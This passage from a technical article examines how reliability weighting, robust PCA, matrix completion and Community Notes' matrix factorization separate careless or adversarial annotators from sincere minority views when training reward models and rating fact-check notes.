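The resulting chatbots usually did better on standard benchmarks, where an AI judge compares their answers with those of a reference model. For Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with DPO, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the reliability estimates, it was 42.5%. The largest gain on MultiPref was for Qwen2.5-7B with SimPO, a variant of DPO, whose raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 69.1% to 85.4%. Llama-3-8B with SimPO gained even more on HelpSteer2, from 6.1% to 26.1% on Arena-Hard, but it had scored 36.9% before any training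 on these preferences. A few results fell slightly, such as Qwen's Arena-Hard score after DPO on MultiPref, which went from 78.2% to 77.1%. Win rates measure how often the AI judge prefers a chatbot's answers, so they can rise whether or not training preserves a minority's preferences.

### When reliability weighting is safe

Estimating annotators' reliability from their agreement with each other is safe if all sincere annotators would give the same answer to each comparison, apart from independent mistakes, and if reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones. Disagreement is then evidence of error, and enough labels per person will separate careful annotators from careless ones. If sincere preferences differ, the first condition fails unless the model allows the correct answer to differ between groups. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Balancing Quality and Variation*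 that filters which assume a single truth often remove people who disagree instead of spammers.

A developer who knows which comparisons are shared can avoid the problem by measuring accuracy only on those. The majority and the minority then both score 100%, the coin-flippers 50% and the reversers 0%. Giving full weight to the first two groups and none to the others restores the sincere vote of 60 to 25 on disputed comparisons. Reversing the reversers' labels would be a mistake on disputed comparisons, because they always oppose the majority, so this would add five votes to the majority and make the result 65 to 25.

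The case for reliability weighting is strong for tasks with one correct answer. These include many standard crowdsourcing tests, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and some judgments of chatbot answers, such as whether a calculation is right. Weighting can even protect a minority. Five annotators who are each right 60% of the time would win an equal vote against one who is right 90% of the time, but with weighting they lose, because their combined weight is 2.03 and the one annotator's is 2.20.

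Huang and colleagues defend using the method for open-ended tasks too. They describe the "latent true preference" as a statistical summary of conflicting opinions, not an attempt to impose one objectively correct answer. But their reliability scores measure how often a person matches that summary, so people with different tastes score lower. Chatbot comparisons often mix questions of fact with questions of taste. If each person has a single weight for both, someone who dislikes the majority's preferred tone will also have less say about whether the arithmetic is correct.

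## Matrix completion that separates shared patterns from outliers

With a single weight per annotator, a developer can count someone's judgments more, less or in reverse, but can't represent someone who agrees with the majority on half of the comparisons and disagrees on the other half. Statisticians who predict film ratings have the same problem, so they give each person several weights. They treat the annotator matrix as low-rank, meaning that its columns are all combinations of a few common patterns, and treat anyone whose column doesn't fit those patterns as an outlier. A minority with a consistent view can then have its own pattern if it is large enough.

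### Two patterns in one table

Write +1 in a cell of the annotator matrix if the annotator chose A, the output that the majority prefers, and −1 if the annotator chose B. The columns of the 100-annotator example then look like this:

| Annotators | Shared comparisons | Disputed comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with the majority view | +1 | +1 |
| 25 with the minority view | +1 | −1 |
| 5 reversing the majority | −1 | −1 |
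| 10 labelling at random | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |

(It doesn't matter which output counts as A. Swapping the two outputs of a comparison reverses the signs along one row, which leaves the rank unchanged.)

Ordinary reward models and the reliability models both amount to a matrix of rank one, in which the minority's column can only be a multiple of the majority's. A matrix of rank two can represent both groups. If one pattern is 1 on shared comparisons and 0 on disputed ones, and the other is the reverse, then the majority's column is the sum of the two patterns and the minority's is the first minus the second. The weights, or loadings, are therefore (+1, +1) for the majority and (+1, −1) for the minority.

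The second pattern also separates the minority from the coin-flippers, which agreement with the majority alone could not do. The minority's column lies in the plane formed by all combinations of the two patterns. A coin-flipper's column points in a random direction, so with m comparisons, on average only 2/m of that column's squared length falls in the plane. This is 0.2% for 1,000 comparisons and 3% for 67, the median number per person in Community Alignment.

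Sincere annotators' columns also deviate from the plane, because their choices are noisy. An annotator whose margins are all +2 or −2 chooses against their own preference 12% of the time, and about 58% of their column's squared length lies in the plane. If the margins are all +0.5 or −0.5, that share drops to about 6%, so it is hard to tell a careful annotator who labelled a few close comparisons from a careless one.

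### Splitting the table into patterns and outliers

Nobody gives the developer the plane in advance. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) would estimate it by finding the plane closest to all the columns in total squared distance, but a single corrupted column can tilt that plane as far as an adversary likes. Robust PCA instead splits the table M into two parts,

$$M = L + C,$$

where L has low rank and C is mostly zero. Developers can define "mostly zero" in two ways, which Vaswani, Bouwmans and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Subspace Learning*, illustrate with surveys. Mistakes and typing errors affect scattered cells, while a malicious participant may fill in a whole questionnaire with wrong answers.

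Both versions choose L and C to minimise

$$\|L\|_* + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(C).$$

The first term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of L. Singular values measure how much of a table lies along each of its independent patterns, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Minimising the rank is computationally intractable, so the first term uses the nuclear norm as a convex substitute. The penalty on C is the sum of the absolute values of its entries when the errors are scattered, or the sum of the lengths of its columns when the outliers are whole annotators. The column penalty makes most columns exactly zero.

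R³M, which adds a penalised correction to each label, is close to the entrywise version in which all columns of L are the same. If the developer knows who gave each label, they could use a column penalty to penalise all of one annotator's corrections as a group.

The entrywise penalty suits accidental errors, but it can also cause a small minority's dissent to be treated as error. Suppose that k people dissent on a share d of the comparisons, that there are more comparisons than annotators, and that λ has its usual value of one over the square root of the table's larger dimension. Comparing the penalties for placing the dissent in L and for treating it as outliers shows that L holds the dissent only if kd is above roughly 1. In the 100-annotator example kd is 12.5, but for five people who dissent on a tenth of the comparisons it is 0.5, and the method would "correct" their labels.

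### What the penalty decides

Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, use the column penalty on a table with no empty cells. For the hundred annotators and a long list of comparisons, we can calculate what their program does. Each column has length √m. If L holds a pattern that k people share, the nuclear norm rises by √(mk). If C holds those k columns, the penalty is λk√m. The pattern therefore goes into L when

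$$\lambda > \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The calculation relies on the majority's and minority's columns being at right angles, which they are when exactly half of the comparisons are disputed. Coin-flippers share no pattern with each other, so k is 1 for each of them. The reversers' column is the majority's column multiplied by −1, so the two groups count as one pattern with k = 65.

| Value of λ | Kept in L | Flagged in C |
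|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | Nobody | All 100 annotators |
| 0.12 to 0.20 | Majority and reversers | Minority and coin-flippers |
| 0.20 to 1 | Majority, minority and reversers | Coin-flippers |
| Above 1 | All 100 annotators | Nobody |

The choice of λ therefore determines how many people must share a taste before the method recognises it. The group must have more than 1/λ² members, which means more than four at λ = 0.5. At any λ, the method cannot distinguish a sincere person whose tastes nobody else shares from someone who answers at random.

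A formula for λ can give a value outside even the wide range from 0.20 to 1. In the theorem of Xu and colleagues, λ is 3/7 divided by the square root of the number of outliers. For ten outliers this gives 0.14, which would remove the coin-flippers and the entire minority. The theorem's conditions exclude a case with so many outliers, so it does not guarantee success here, but a developer who borrowed only the formula would not learn this from it.

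Careless annotators can also share a pattern. If everyone sees the two outputs in the same order, ten people who always click the left button produce ten identical columns, and these columns stay in L whenever λ is above 0.32. Randomising the order separately for each person prevents this, because the labels from always clicking left are then random and independent across people.

### Bad annotators who fit the patterns

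The five reversers lie exactly in the plane, so we can't detect them by their distance from it. Xu and colleagues state that nobody can identify a corrupted column that lies in the true space, and their theorem guarantees finding only those outside it. The reversers' loadings of (−1, −1) do distinguish them, because both sincere groups have a positive loading on shared comparisons and the reversers have a negative one.

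To use this sign, the developer has to know which comparisons are shared. The table alone is also consistent with the five being sincere people whose tastes are opposite to the majority's, with every comparison disputed. A few trusted labels, for example on comparisons where one answer contains a plain arithmetic error, would show which explanation is right. The developer could then remove the reversers as well as the coin-flippers.

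Adversaries can avoid this check by answering shared comparisons honestly and opposing the majority only on disputed ones. Their loadings are then (+1, −1), the same as the minority's. If the five reversers did this, the cleaned vote on disputed comparisons would be 60 to 30, with a margin of 0.69 instead of 0.88. They would no longer harm the shared comparisons, though.

### Incoherence and the size of the minority

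Theorems about corrupted columns have to cover attackers who coordinate, and the number of corrupted columns they allow depends on how many honest people support each pattern. Suppose L has n honest columns and rank r, with singular value decomposition L = UΣVᵀ. The leverage of annotator j is the squared length of row j of V. Each leverage lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to r. A leverage of 1 means one direction in the space of patterns depends on that person alone, so nobody can tell whether that direction comes from a real taste or a corrupted column.

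The incoherence parameter μ is the smallest number for which

$$\max_j \|V^\top e_j\|^2 \le \frac{\mu r}{n},$$

where Vᵀeⱼ is row j of V written as a column. If everyone has the same leverage, μ is 1.

For two groups the calculation is short. Let a be the majority's column and b the minority's, with k people in the minority. Every row of L is a combination of two lists, one with a 1 for each majority member and 0 elsewhere, the other with a 1 for each minority member and 0 elsewhere. These lists are at right angles. Scaled to length 1, they have entries of 1/√(n − k) and 1/√k. Each majority member therefore has a leverage of 1/(n − k), and each minority member has a leverage of 1/k. In the example these are 1/60 and 1/25. The largest leverage is 1/k, so

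$$\mu r = \frac{n}{k} = \frac{85}{25} = 3.4.$$

Outlier Pursuit provably finds the true space if the ratio of corrupted to honest columns is at most (9/121)/(μr). Substituting n/k for μr gives

$$\text{corrupted columns} \le \frac{9}{121}\,k \approx 0.074\,k.$$

The total number of annotators cancels out, so the number of corrupted columns the theorem tolerates depends on the size of the smallest group. Recruiting a thousand more people with the majority view would not raise it. With a minority of 25, the theorem tolerates one corrupted column (1.86 before rounding down), and tolerating ten would require a minority of 135. If the table also contains noise, the constant falls from 9/121 to 9/1024. A minority of 25 is then too small for even one corrupted column, and tolerating ten would require a minority of 1,138.

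Part of this limitation is unavoidable. The table does not show which of two groups of k people is sincere, so no method can guarantee to withstand k or more coordinated outliers while preserving a minority of k. Outlier Pursuit may work with between 0.074k and k outliers, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The ten coin-flippers are also much easier to handle than ten coordinated outliers. The program separates them from the minority of 25 at any λ between 0.20 and 1, although their number is well above the guaranteed limit.

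### Recovery from a mostly empty table

Real annotator matrices are nearly empty, so an algorithm has to fill in missing cells and find the bad columns at the same time. *Matrix completion with column manipulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2011) extends Outlier Pursuit to this case. Its algorithm first randomly discards some entries from columns that have unusually many, so that a manipulator who labels everything cannot dominate. It then solves the same minimisation, but requires L + C to match M only in the observed cells that remain.

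The proof assumes that each honest annotator labels every comparison with probability at least p, independently of the other cells. It also assumes that which cells the honest annotators label is independent of what the corrupted columns contain, though Chen and colleagues suspect this assumption is unnecessary. Corrupted annotators may choose both their labels and the comparisons they label. The rows of L must be incoherent as well as the columns.

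Let m be the number of comparisons, n the number of honest annotators and n_c the number of corrupted ones. If the algorithm trims columns at the right level, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − 20(m + n)⁻⁵ when

$$p \ge c_1\,\frac{\mu r\log^2(m+n)}{\min(m,n)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n_c}{n} \le c_2\,\frac{p}{(\mu r)^{3/2}\log^3(m+n)}.$$

The paper does not specify the constants c₁ and c₂. Success means that L is correct for all honest annotators and that C flags none of them. Some corrupted columns may go unflagged, but only if their visible labels are consistent with the true patterns.

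Requiring incoherent rows also makes a minority that rarely dissents hard to recover, even if it has many members. If a share d of the comparisons is disputed, each disputed row has a leverage of 1/(dm), so μr is at least 1/d as well as at least n/k. In the example, 1/d is 2. If one comparison in twenty were disputed, 1/d would be 20, and the theorem would require about six times as many labels as it does when μr is 3.4.

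The tolerance for corruption also falls faster than in a full table. When μr is n/k, the number of corrupted columns allowed is proportional to

$$\frac{p\,k^{3/2}}{\sqrt{n}\,\log^3(m+n)}.$$

Halving the minority divides this by 2.8, and adding majority members now reduces it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that for a full table their bound is weaker than the one for Outlier Pursuit by a factor of √(μr) log³(m + n), which they call small. For the hundred annotators and 1,000 comparisons, it is about 630.

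Real data such as MultiPref are far from meeting the first condition. MultiPref's table has many more rows than columns, so the condition requires at least c₁μr log²(m + n) honest labels per comparison. With two patterns and the best possible incoherence, μr is 2, and the requirement is 172c₁ labels. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, so the theorem would apply only if c₁ were below about 0.02.

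A sharper proof could not remove the problem altogether, because Chen and colleagues also prove that if n_c/n is at least 2p/(μr), then for some tables of equal height and width every algorithm fails with probability at least 1/16. Their explanation applies directly to annotation. Suppose that about four honest people label each comparison, and that five manipulators all give the false answer on one comparison but label everything else exactly as honest people would. That comparison then has five false labels and about four honest ones, and the manipulators' other labels can't be used to identify them.

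Simulations gave better results than the theorem guarantees. In one test with a 400 × 400 table of rank four, the manipulators copied a real user's visible ratings and chose random values for other cells. The algorithm had consistently lower errors than standard matrix completion and entrywise robust PCA. When the corrupted columns were independent random numbers, it recovered 200 honest columns among 800 corrupted ones. This fits the calculation for coin-flippers, who do not reinforce each other. But the honest entries in these tests were exact real numbers, which contain much more information than a choice between A and B.

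λ is still hard to choose. The theorem's formula gives 0.75 for the hundred annotators and 1,000 comparisons, which is in the right range, but the formula requires μr, which a developer does not know in advance. In practice, Chen and colleagues suggest replacing 2μr with a constant such as 50. Here that would give a λ of about 1.9, and the algorithm would flag no annotators.

Chen and colleagues list users with atypical preferences among the columns that C might contain, so being flagged is not evidence of malice. They promise only that such users will not spoil the predictions for everyone else. That is acceptable for a film site, which loses little if it predicts a few eccentric customers' preferences badly, but a developer who uses the flags to decide whose preferences count takes a larger risk.

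### Noisy ratings and whole stars

The exact recovery theorem has no allowance for slips by honest annotators. Klopp, Lounici and Tsybakov (2014), in *Robust Matrix Completion*, add random noise to every rating and replace the exact match between L + C and M with a squared-error term. They need neither incoherence nor knowledge of the rank, only an upper limit on the size of the entries. For corrupted columns, the average squared error per cell, in L and C together, is at most a constant and a logarithmic factor times

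$$\frac{r\max(m,\,n_{\text{all}}) + N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{good}}} + \frac{n_c}{n_{\text{all}}},$$

where N_good and N_bad are the numbers of honest and corrupted labels, and n_all is the number of annotators of both kinds. Klopp and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

They can do without incoherence because they no longer require exact recovery, but the average error over the whole table can be small even when the estimate is wrong about a small group. Suppose the estimate gives everyone the majority's column. Each minority member's entry is then wrong by 2 on disputed comparisons, a squared error of 4. If half of the comparisons are disputed, a minority of k people out of 100 adds 0.02k to the average squared error. With 15 corrupted annotators, the last term of the bound alone is 0.15. Even with a constant of 1 and no logarithmic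 factor, the bound would therefore allow an estimate that replaces the preferences of a seven-person minority with the majority's.

The first term is also large for a dataset like MultiPref. With two patterns and four labels per comparison, it is at least 0.5, while estimating zero in every cell would give an average squared error of 1. Binary labels also violate the proof's assumption that the noise is independent of which cell the annotator fills in, because labels are noisier when the annotator is undecided than when they have a strong preference.

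*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) introduces Robust Discrete Matrix Completion, a more recent method that predicts whole stars instead of arbitrary numbers. It keeps two copies of the table, one that may contain only permitted ratings and one that has a low nuclear norm, and gradually forces them to match. A robust loss limits how much any single rating can influence the result.

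They tested the method on 943 people's ratings of 939 films from the MovieLens dataset, after adding fake profiles that gave one popular film the lowest rating. The number of fake profiles was between 10% and 20% of the number of real ratings for that film. With the new method, the film's average predicted rating hardly changed. With two established methods, one of them a neural network, it fell further as the number of fake profiles grew. Without fake profiles, the new method's average error was about 0.73 stars, the same as one established method's. A variant of that established method that rounds to whole stars did slightly better, at 0.69.

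A stable average is the right goal if all the extra one-star ratings are fake. If 15% of sincere viewers had disliked the film, a good recommender would have lowered its predictions for people with similar tastes, and we can't tell from the average alone whether the new method would do this. Archimbaud and colleagues warn of a related problem, which is that standard outlier detection may discard an entire extreme category, such as all one-star ratings. So they prefer to limit the influence of suspicious ratings during fitting instead of removing them first.

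The robust loss helps little when the data are only choices between A and B. It protects against ratings that are far from the prediction, but when ratings and predictions can take only two values, every wrong prediction is off by the same amount. The paper's three robust losses and the ordinary squared loss are then all proportional to the number of mismatches.

Missing ratings are a smaller problem for preference data than for film ratings, because a developer usually decides which comparisons an annotator sees and can randomise them. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, which breaks the assumption that cells are filled at random. Archimbaud and colleagues found larger errors on songs that listeners had chosen to rate than on songs assigned at random.

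### Reward models with several scores

Filling in a table helps only with comparisons that are already in it, whereas a reward model has to score new text. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, combine the two ideas. Their network produces B scores for each response instead of one, and annotator i has a list of weights wᵢ. The personal reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top R(x,y),$$

where x is the prompt, y the response and R(x, y) the list of B basis scores. Training fits the network and everyone's weights together with the Bradley–Terry loss. For a new person, the developer keeps the network fixed and fits only B weights.

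LoRe does not need several people to label the same comparison. In an ordinary rank-two table, each comparison's row has two unknown numbers of its own, and a single label cannot determine them. LoRe computes these numbers from the text, so what it learns from one comparison carries over to similar ones.

LoRe has an equivalent of L but none of C. Each annotator's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, so every annotator receives a valid personal reward model, however they labelled. Suppose the network has learned two basis scores, one with the majority's margins and one with the minority's. The majority's margin is +2 on both shared and disputed comparisons, while the minority's is +2 on shared comparisons and −2 on disputed ones. Any permitted combination gives +2 on shared comparisons, so LoRe can't represent the reversers, and the closest fit for them is the minority's reward model.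 A coin-flipper receives equal weights, as does a person with no opinion on the disputed comparisons.

In this example, the restriction makes the reversers harmless on shared comparisons but raises the apparent size of the minority from 25 to 30. The developer can still spot the reversers because the model fits them poorly. Their average logistic loss is 1.13, compared with 0.91 for the coin-flippers, 0.13 for real minority members, and 0.69 for a model that predicts 50% every time. But if the network had a third basis score, it could use that score to fit the reversers as well as anyone else.

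LoRe also averages each person's loss over their own labels before summing across people, so someone with five labels influences the basis scores about as much as someone with 500. Like trimming, this limits the influence of a single attacker who submits many labels, but an attacker can gain influence by opening many accounts and labeling a little with each.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) drops the restriction and allows negative weights. Its system uses personal reward models as a jury that votes on candidate responses. With negative weights, a reverser's reward model would be the majority's with its sign changed, so it would vote for the worse response on shared comparisons. The negative sign would make this annotator easier to find, but it does not prove bad faith, and it is suspicious only on something that all sincere people value. Freedman's simulated annotators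 represent moral outlooks from three centuries, and some sincere groups have negative average weights. For example, most of those from the sixteenth century give a negative weight to equality, and most of those from the twenty-first give a negative weight to purity.

Fitting weights for a new person takes few labels. According to Freedman, earlier work on reward bases found that ten comparisons can be enough. Ten labels are much less useful for judging whether the person was paying attention. For example, a test could use five shared and five disputed comparisons, with margins of 2 in either direction, and accept anyone who matches the majority's or the minority's pattern on at least eight. About 11% of people answering at random would pass, and about 11% of sincere annotators would match their own group's pattern on fewer than eight.

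### From exact ratings to single choices

The theorems about corrupted columns concern numerical tables, and the theory for pairwise choices is less complete. *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data* (Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser, 2025) studies users who compare pairs of items and whose scores for those items form a low-rank table. It proves that an efficient algorithm finds the true scores even if each user compares only a few pairs. The theorem does not cover corrupted users, and it requires incoherence, randomly chosen pairs and a starting point close to the solution, though simulations suggest that the starting point matters less.

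It also assumes that the data contain each user's exact probability of choosing one item over the other, not a single choice. Sankagiri and colleagues leave binary choices to future work. In practice, to estimate a probability near 50% with a standard error of five percentage points, a developer would have to ask the same person the same question about 100 times, and the answers would have to be independent.

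*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies robust PCA to comparisons of chatbot answers, but only after averaging over annotators. For each prompt, it builds a table with a row and a column for every response, and each cell holds the share of votes that one response won against another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of these shares form a matrix of rank two. The algorithm fills in missing cells, separates scattered corruption from the low-rank part and ranks the responses.

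For a table without missing cells, Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of votes per pair that contains the factor 16,384 n² log² n, where n is the number of responses. For 15 responses, this factor is about 27 million. Their experiment used one prompt, a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, with 15 chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4 Turbo. They deleted 10% of the cells, corrupted 10%, and recovered the correct ranking. The data contained only one ranking and simulated corruption, so the experiment could not show whether the method preserves or erases a minority view. Even if there had been a minority view, averaging would have removed it before robust PCA began.

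Chen et al. and Archimbaud et al. removed or resisted false ratings, but not in a reward model for language. LoRe represents several tastes in such a model but has no outlier term. Neither line of work shows that a language-model reward model can do both at once. A direct test would take two groups with known, opposed preferences, add annotators who answer at random and annotators who reverse their answers, and report separately how many bad annotators and how many members of the minority group the method removed. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, does apply matrix factorization to people who really disagree.

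## Community Notes: matrix factorization with real disputes and manipulation

Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, can write a short note under a post they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The system, Community Notes, shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X releases the ratings and the scoring code, so researchers can study how well matrix factorization performs when political disagreement is lasting and some people try to cheat. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) count 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes up to January 2025 in *Gaming Consensus*. Only 7.9% of the notes had the status "helpful", and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. Meta initially based its own system on X's code, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

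### Separating quality from viewpoint

An early version of the system published a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", which one large camp could achieve without any support from the other. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced this rule with a model of each rating. With "helpful" coded as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, the predicted rating of note n by rater u is

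$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is a global mean, and the rater intercept i_u measures how lenient the rater is. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The scale is whichever single dimension best explains who agrees with whom, and its meaning is not set in advance. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the designers kept to one dimension to avoid overfitting when there were few contributors.

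The note intercept i_n is the approval that the other terms don't account for. The model resembles the rank-two table of the previous section, except that everyone has a loading of 1 on the shared pattern. The fit minimises squared errors plus penalties of 0.15 on squared intercepts and 0.03 on squared factors. Because the intercept penalty is five times the factor penalty, the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint wherever possible.

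For example, suppose that one camp has a factor of +0.5 and the other −0.5, and that μ and i_u add up to 0.42 for everyone. (This is the average in the simulations of Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.) Holding those values fixed, we can calculate the intercept of a new note with and without the viewpoint term:

| Ratings of the note | Share "helpful" | Intercept without viewpoints | Intercept with viewpoints |
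|---|---|---|---|
| 60 from one camp and 25 from the other, all helpful | 100% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 60 helpful from one camp, 25 not helpful from the other | 71% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 95 helpful from one camp, 5 not helpful from the other | 95% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 60 helpful from one camp, none from the other | 100% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Under its basic rule, X publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. A note with an intercept below −0.05 counts as "not helpful". Only the first of the four notes in the table qualifies for publication. The third would have easily passed the old 84% rule, but five dissenters from the other camp block it. The fourth fails only because the penalties are unequal; if both were 0.03, its intercept would be 0.45.

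A note's intercept is the predicted approval, above the baseline, of a rater whose factor is zero, so it depends on where zero lies. The ratings alone don't determine this. Adding 0.5 to every rater's factor and subtracting half of each note's factor from its intercept would leave every prediction unchanged, but it would put the second camp at zero, and that camp's ratings alone would then set the intercept. The penalties determine which of these equivalent fits is used, and the heavy penalty on intercepts favours a zero point between the camps.

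### Judging raters by settled notes

A second round of scoring uses only the ratings of people with a good record. According to an older copy of the system's documentation, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater's score is

$$\frac{s-10h}{t},$$

where t is the number of valid ratings, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is how often the person rated a strongly abusive note "helpful". A valid rating is one that the person gave before they could have known the outcome. The cut-off is 0.66, so someone with 30 valid ratings needs 20 matches, and a single "helpful" for an abusive note cancels ten of them. Raters also need at least ten ratings in total.

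This resembles the agreement filter that removed the whole minority in the 100-annotator example, except that it counts only notes that end up as "helpful" or "not helpful". A note that divides the camps, like the second one in the table, gets an intercept between the two thresholds and therefore no status, so neither camp loses points for its ratings of that note. In effect, the filter measures accuracy mostly on notes the camps agree on.

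The filter may still put pressure on raters with minority views. In September 2022, the platform began basing the right to write notes on a similar measure of agreement. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after October 1, 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between ratings and the model's viewpoint term fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Posts on controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes.

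Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. People who were already rating before the change shifted more than newcomers did, which makes turnover a less likely explanation. But Twitter also changed owners that October, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two events. If they are right, a developer who pays annotators according to their agreement with others could lose the minority's real preferences before applying any statistical method.

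### Simulated bias and bad raters

The true quality of real notes is unknown, so Truong and colleagues ran the open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. They generated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, assigned each true values for the model's terms, and distributed about 1.84 million ratings among them in the same uneven pattern as on X. They then compared the notes the algorithm published with those whose true values met the thresholds.

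Honest raters alone produced many errors. With no polarization and no tendency to rate one's own side, between 30% and 40% of the helpful notes stayed unpublished. That share rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. In a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it was 1.3%. The smaller test also used notes that varied less in quality, so complete ratings may not explain the whole difference.

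The share of published notes that fell short of the thresholds reached almost 80% when the notes were highly polarized. But many such errors are mild. In the baseline condition, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those that should have been published.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters who rated unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The filter removed most of the bad raters below that level, but above it they shifted the consensus the filter uses as its standard, so it no longer detected them.

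The low publication ceiling probably contributes to this. By the table's arithmetic, a note that everyone in two equally large camps rates helpful has an intercept of 0.50, which falls to 0.40 if 12% of the raters switch to "not helpful". The close match with the simulation may be partly luck, since the algorithm would also adjust its other terms. But the calculation shows why tolerance can be far below one half when good notes only just clear the decision threshold.

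Bad raters who targeted only the notes on one side had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every helpful note on that side. Notes from the other side were published about as often as before. The required share may be higher because the viewpoint term can absorb part of a one-sided campaign, which looks like partisanship. When honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate according to viewpoint, between 5% and 19% was enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. However, these bad raters knew each note's true helpfulness, which real ones would have to guess.

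Some people organize campaigns against particular notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a public note "not helpful". The note lost its public status after about a day. The timing suggests the appeal worked, but ratings from other people could have had the same effect.

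### Weighting raters by sensitivity to quality

Once the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint, it gives every remaining rater the same influence on a note's intercept. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u\, i_n + f_u f_n, \qquad \rho_u \ge 0.$$

The quality sensitivity ρ measures how strongly a person's ratings follow the note intercepts after subtracting leniency and viewpoint. A penalty pulls it towards 1, the standard model's value. Let d be the rating minus μ, i_u and the viewpoint term, and let λ be the strength of the penalty. With the other terms fixed, the best value is

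$$\rho_u = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_n d_{un}\, i_n + \lambda}{\sum_n i_n^2 + \lambda}\right).$$

For the hundred annotators, with choices again coded as +1 and −1, suppose the intercept is 1 on shared comparisons and 0 on disputed ones. With enough labels, ρ is 1 for both the majority and the minority, because the viewpoint term explains the minority's dissent. It is close to 0 for the coin-flippers and exactly 0 for the reversers. So the model separates the minority from the coin-flippers, as the rank-two table did.

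The protection covers only disagreement along the one dimension. If a rater dissents for an unrelated reason on a fifth of the comparisons that everyone else agrees on, four fifths of the products in the numerator are positive and one fifth are negative, so ρ is about 0.6. Goyal and colleagues expect a rater who spots a flaw that others miss to regain influence once later ratings confirm the objection, but later ratings may never confirm an objection based on taste.

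Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. Most raters kept close to the standard influence, but the lowest 1% had less than half of it. To see how quickly the estimates settled, they compared scores based on a note's first few ratings, or on small random samples, with each model's own later estimate. In the random samples, the new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. They acknowledge that a model could also do well on this test by converging quickly to a wrong answer.

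In synthetic data with known quality, 10% to 50% of raters were bad: partisans who ignored quality, random clickers, and people who always gave the same rating. The probability that a randomly chosen good rater had a higher estimated ρ than a randomly chosen bad one (the AUC) was between 0.949 and 0.967. With 30% bad raters, the squared error of the standardized quality scores fell from 0.194 to 0.143. The bad raters had a true ρ of zero by design, so the data suited the model.

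In a harder test, of coordination, Goyal and colleagues simulated 100 groups of raters with real, established records who rated good notes from the other side "not helpful". The squared displacement of the targeted notes' scores was 8% smaller than under the standard model with ten raters per group, 39% smaller with 40 and 31% smaller with 80. The attack still moved the scores considerably, because people with good records start with full influence. An attacker could also deliberately build such a record.

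Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a different weight, based on how well the standard model predicts a person's ratings. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority in the same way keeps their influence, and the method predicted unseen ratings better than the deployed algorithm. Goyal and colleagues object that pure partisans and people who always click "helpful" are also very predictable. When they calculated a similar weight on their own data, it rose sharply with a rater's partisanship. The objection is convincing if the aim is to estimate quality, since predicting ratings well is a different task. Predictable partisans are less of a problem for a developer who wants to represent each camp's preferences.

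### Faking agreement between camps

Requiring agreement between camps makes simple vote-stuffing less effective, but it gives disproportionate influence to a small camp and to anyone who can pass for a member of it. Selvam and colleagues show that coordinated accounts could exploit this in the core factorization by appearing to hold different viewpoints and then supporting the same note. Their analysis leaves out several safeguards in X's production system, including detection of groups that rate together, a model that predicts whether a note's status will flip, and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings. The result therefore shows a weakness in the factorization but does not measure how often such an attack would succeed on X. X has since added defences against this kind of manipulation. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth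 was an intern there.

### From notes to reward models

A reward model could use the same division, with one score for what all camps value and another for what divides them. The rater intercept can also absorb a rater's habit of always clicking the left button, if the developer codes each choice by its position on the screen. Assigning comparisons at random would avoid the errors that arise on X when raters choose what to rate.

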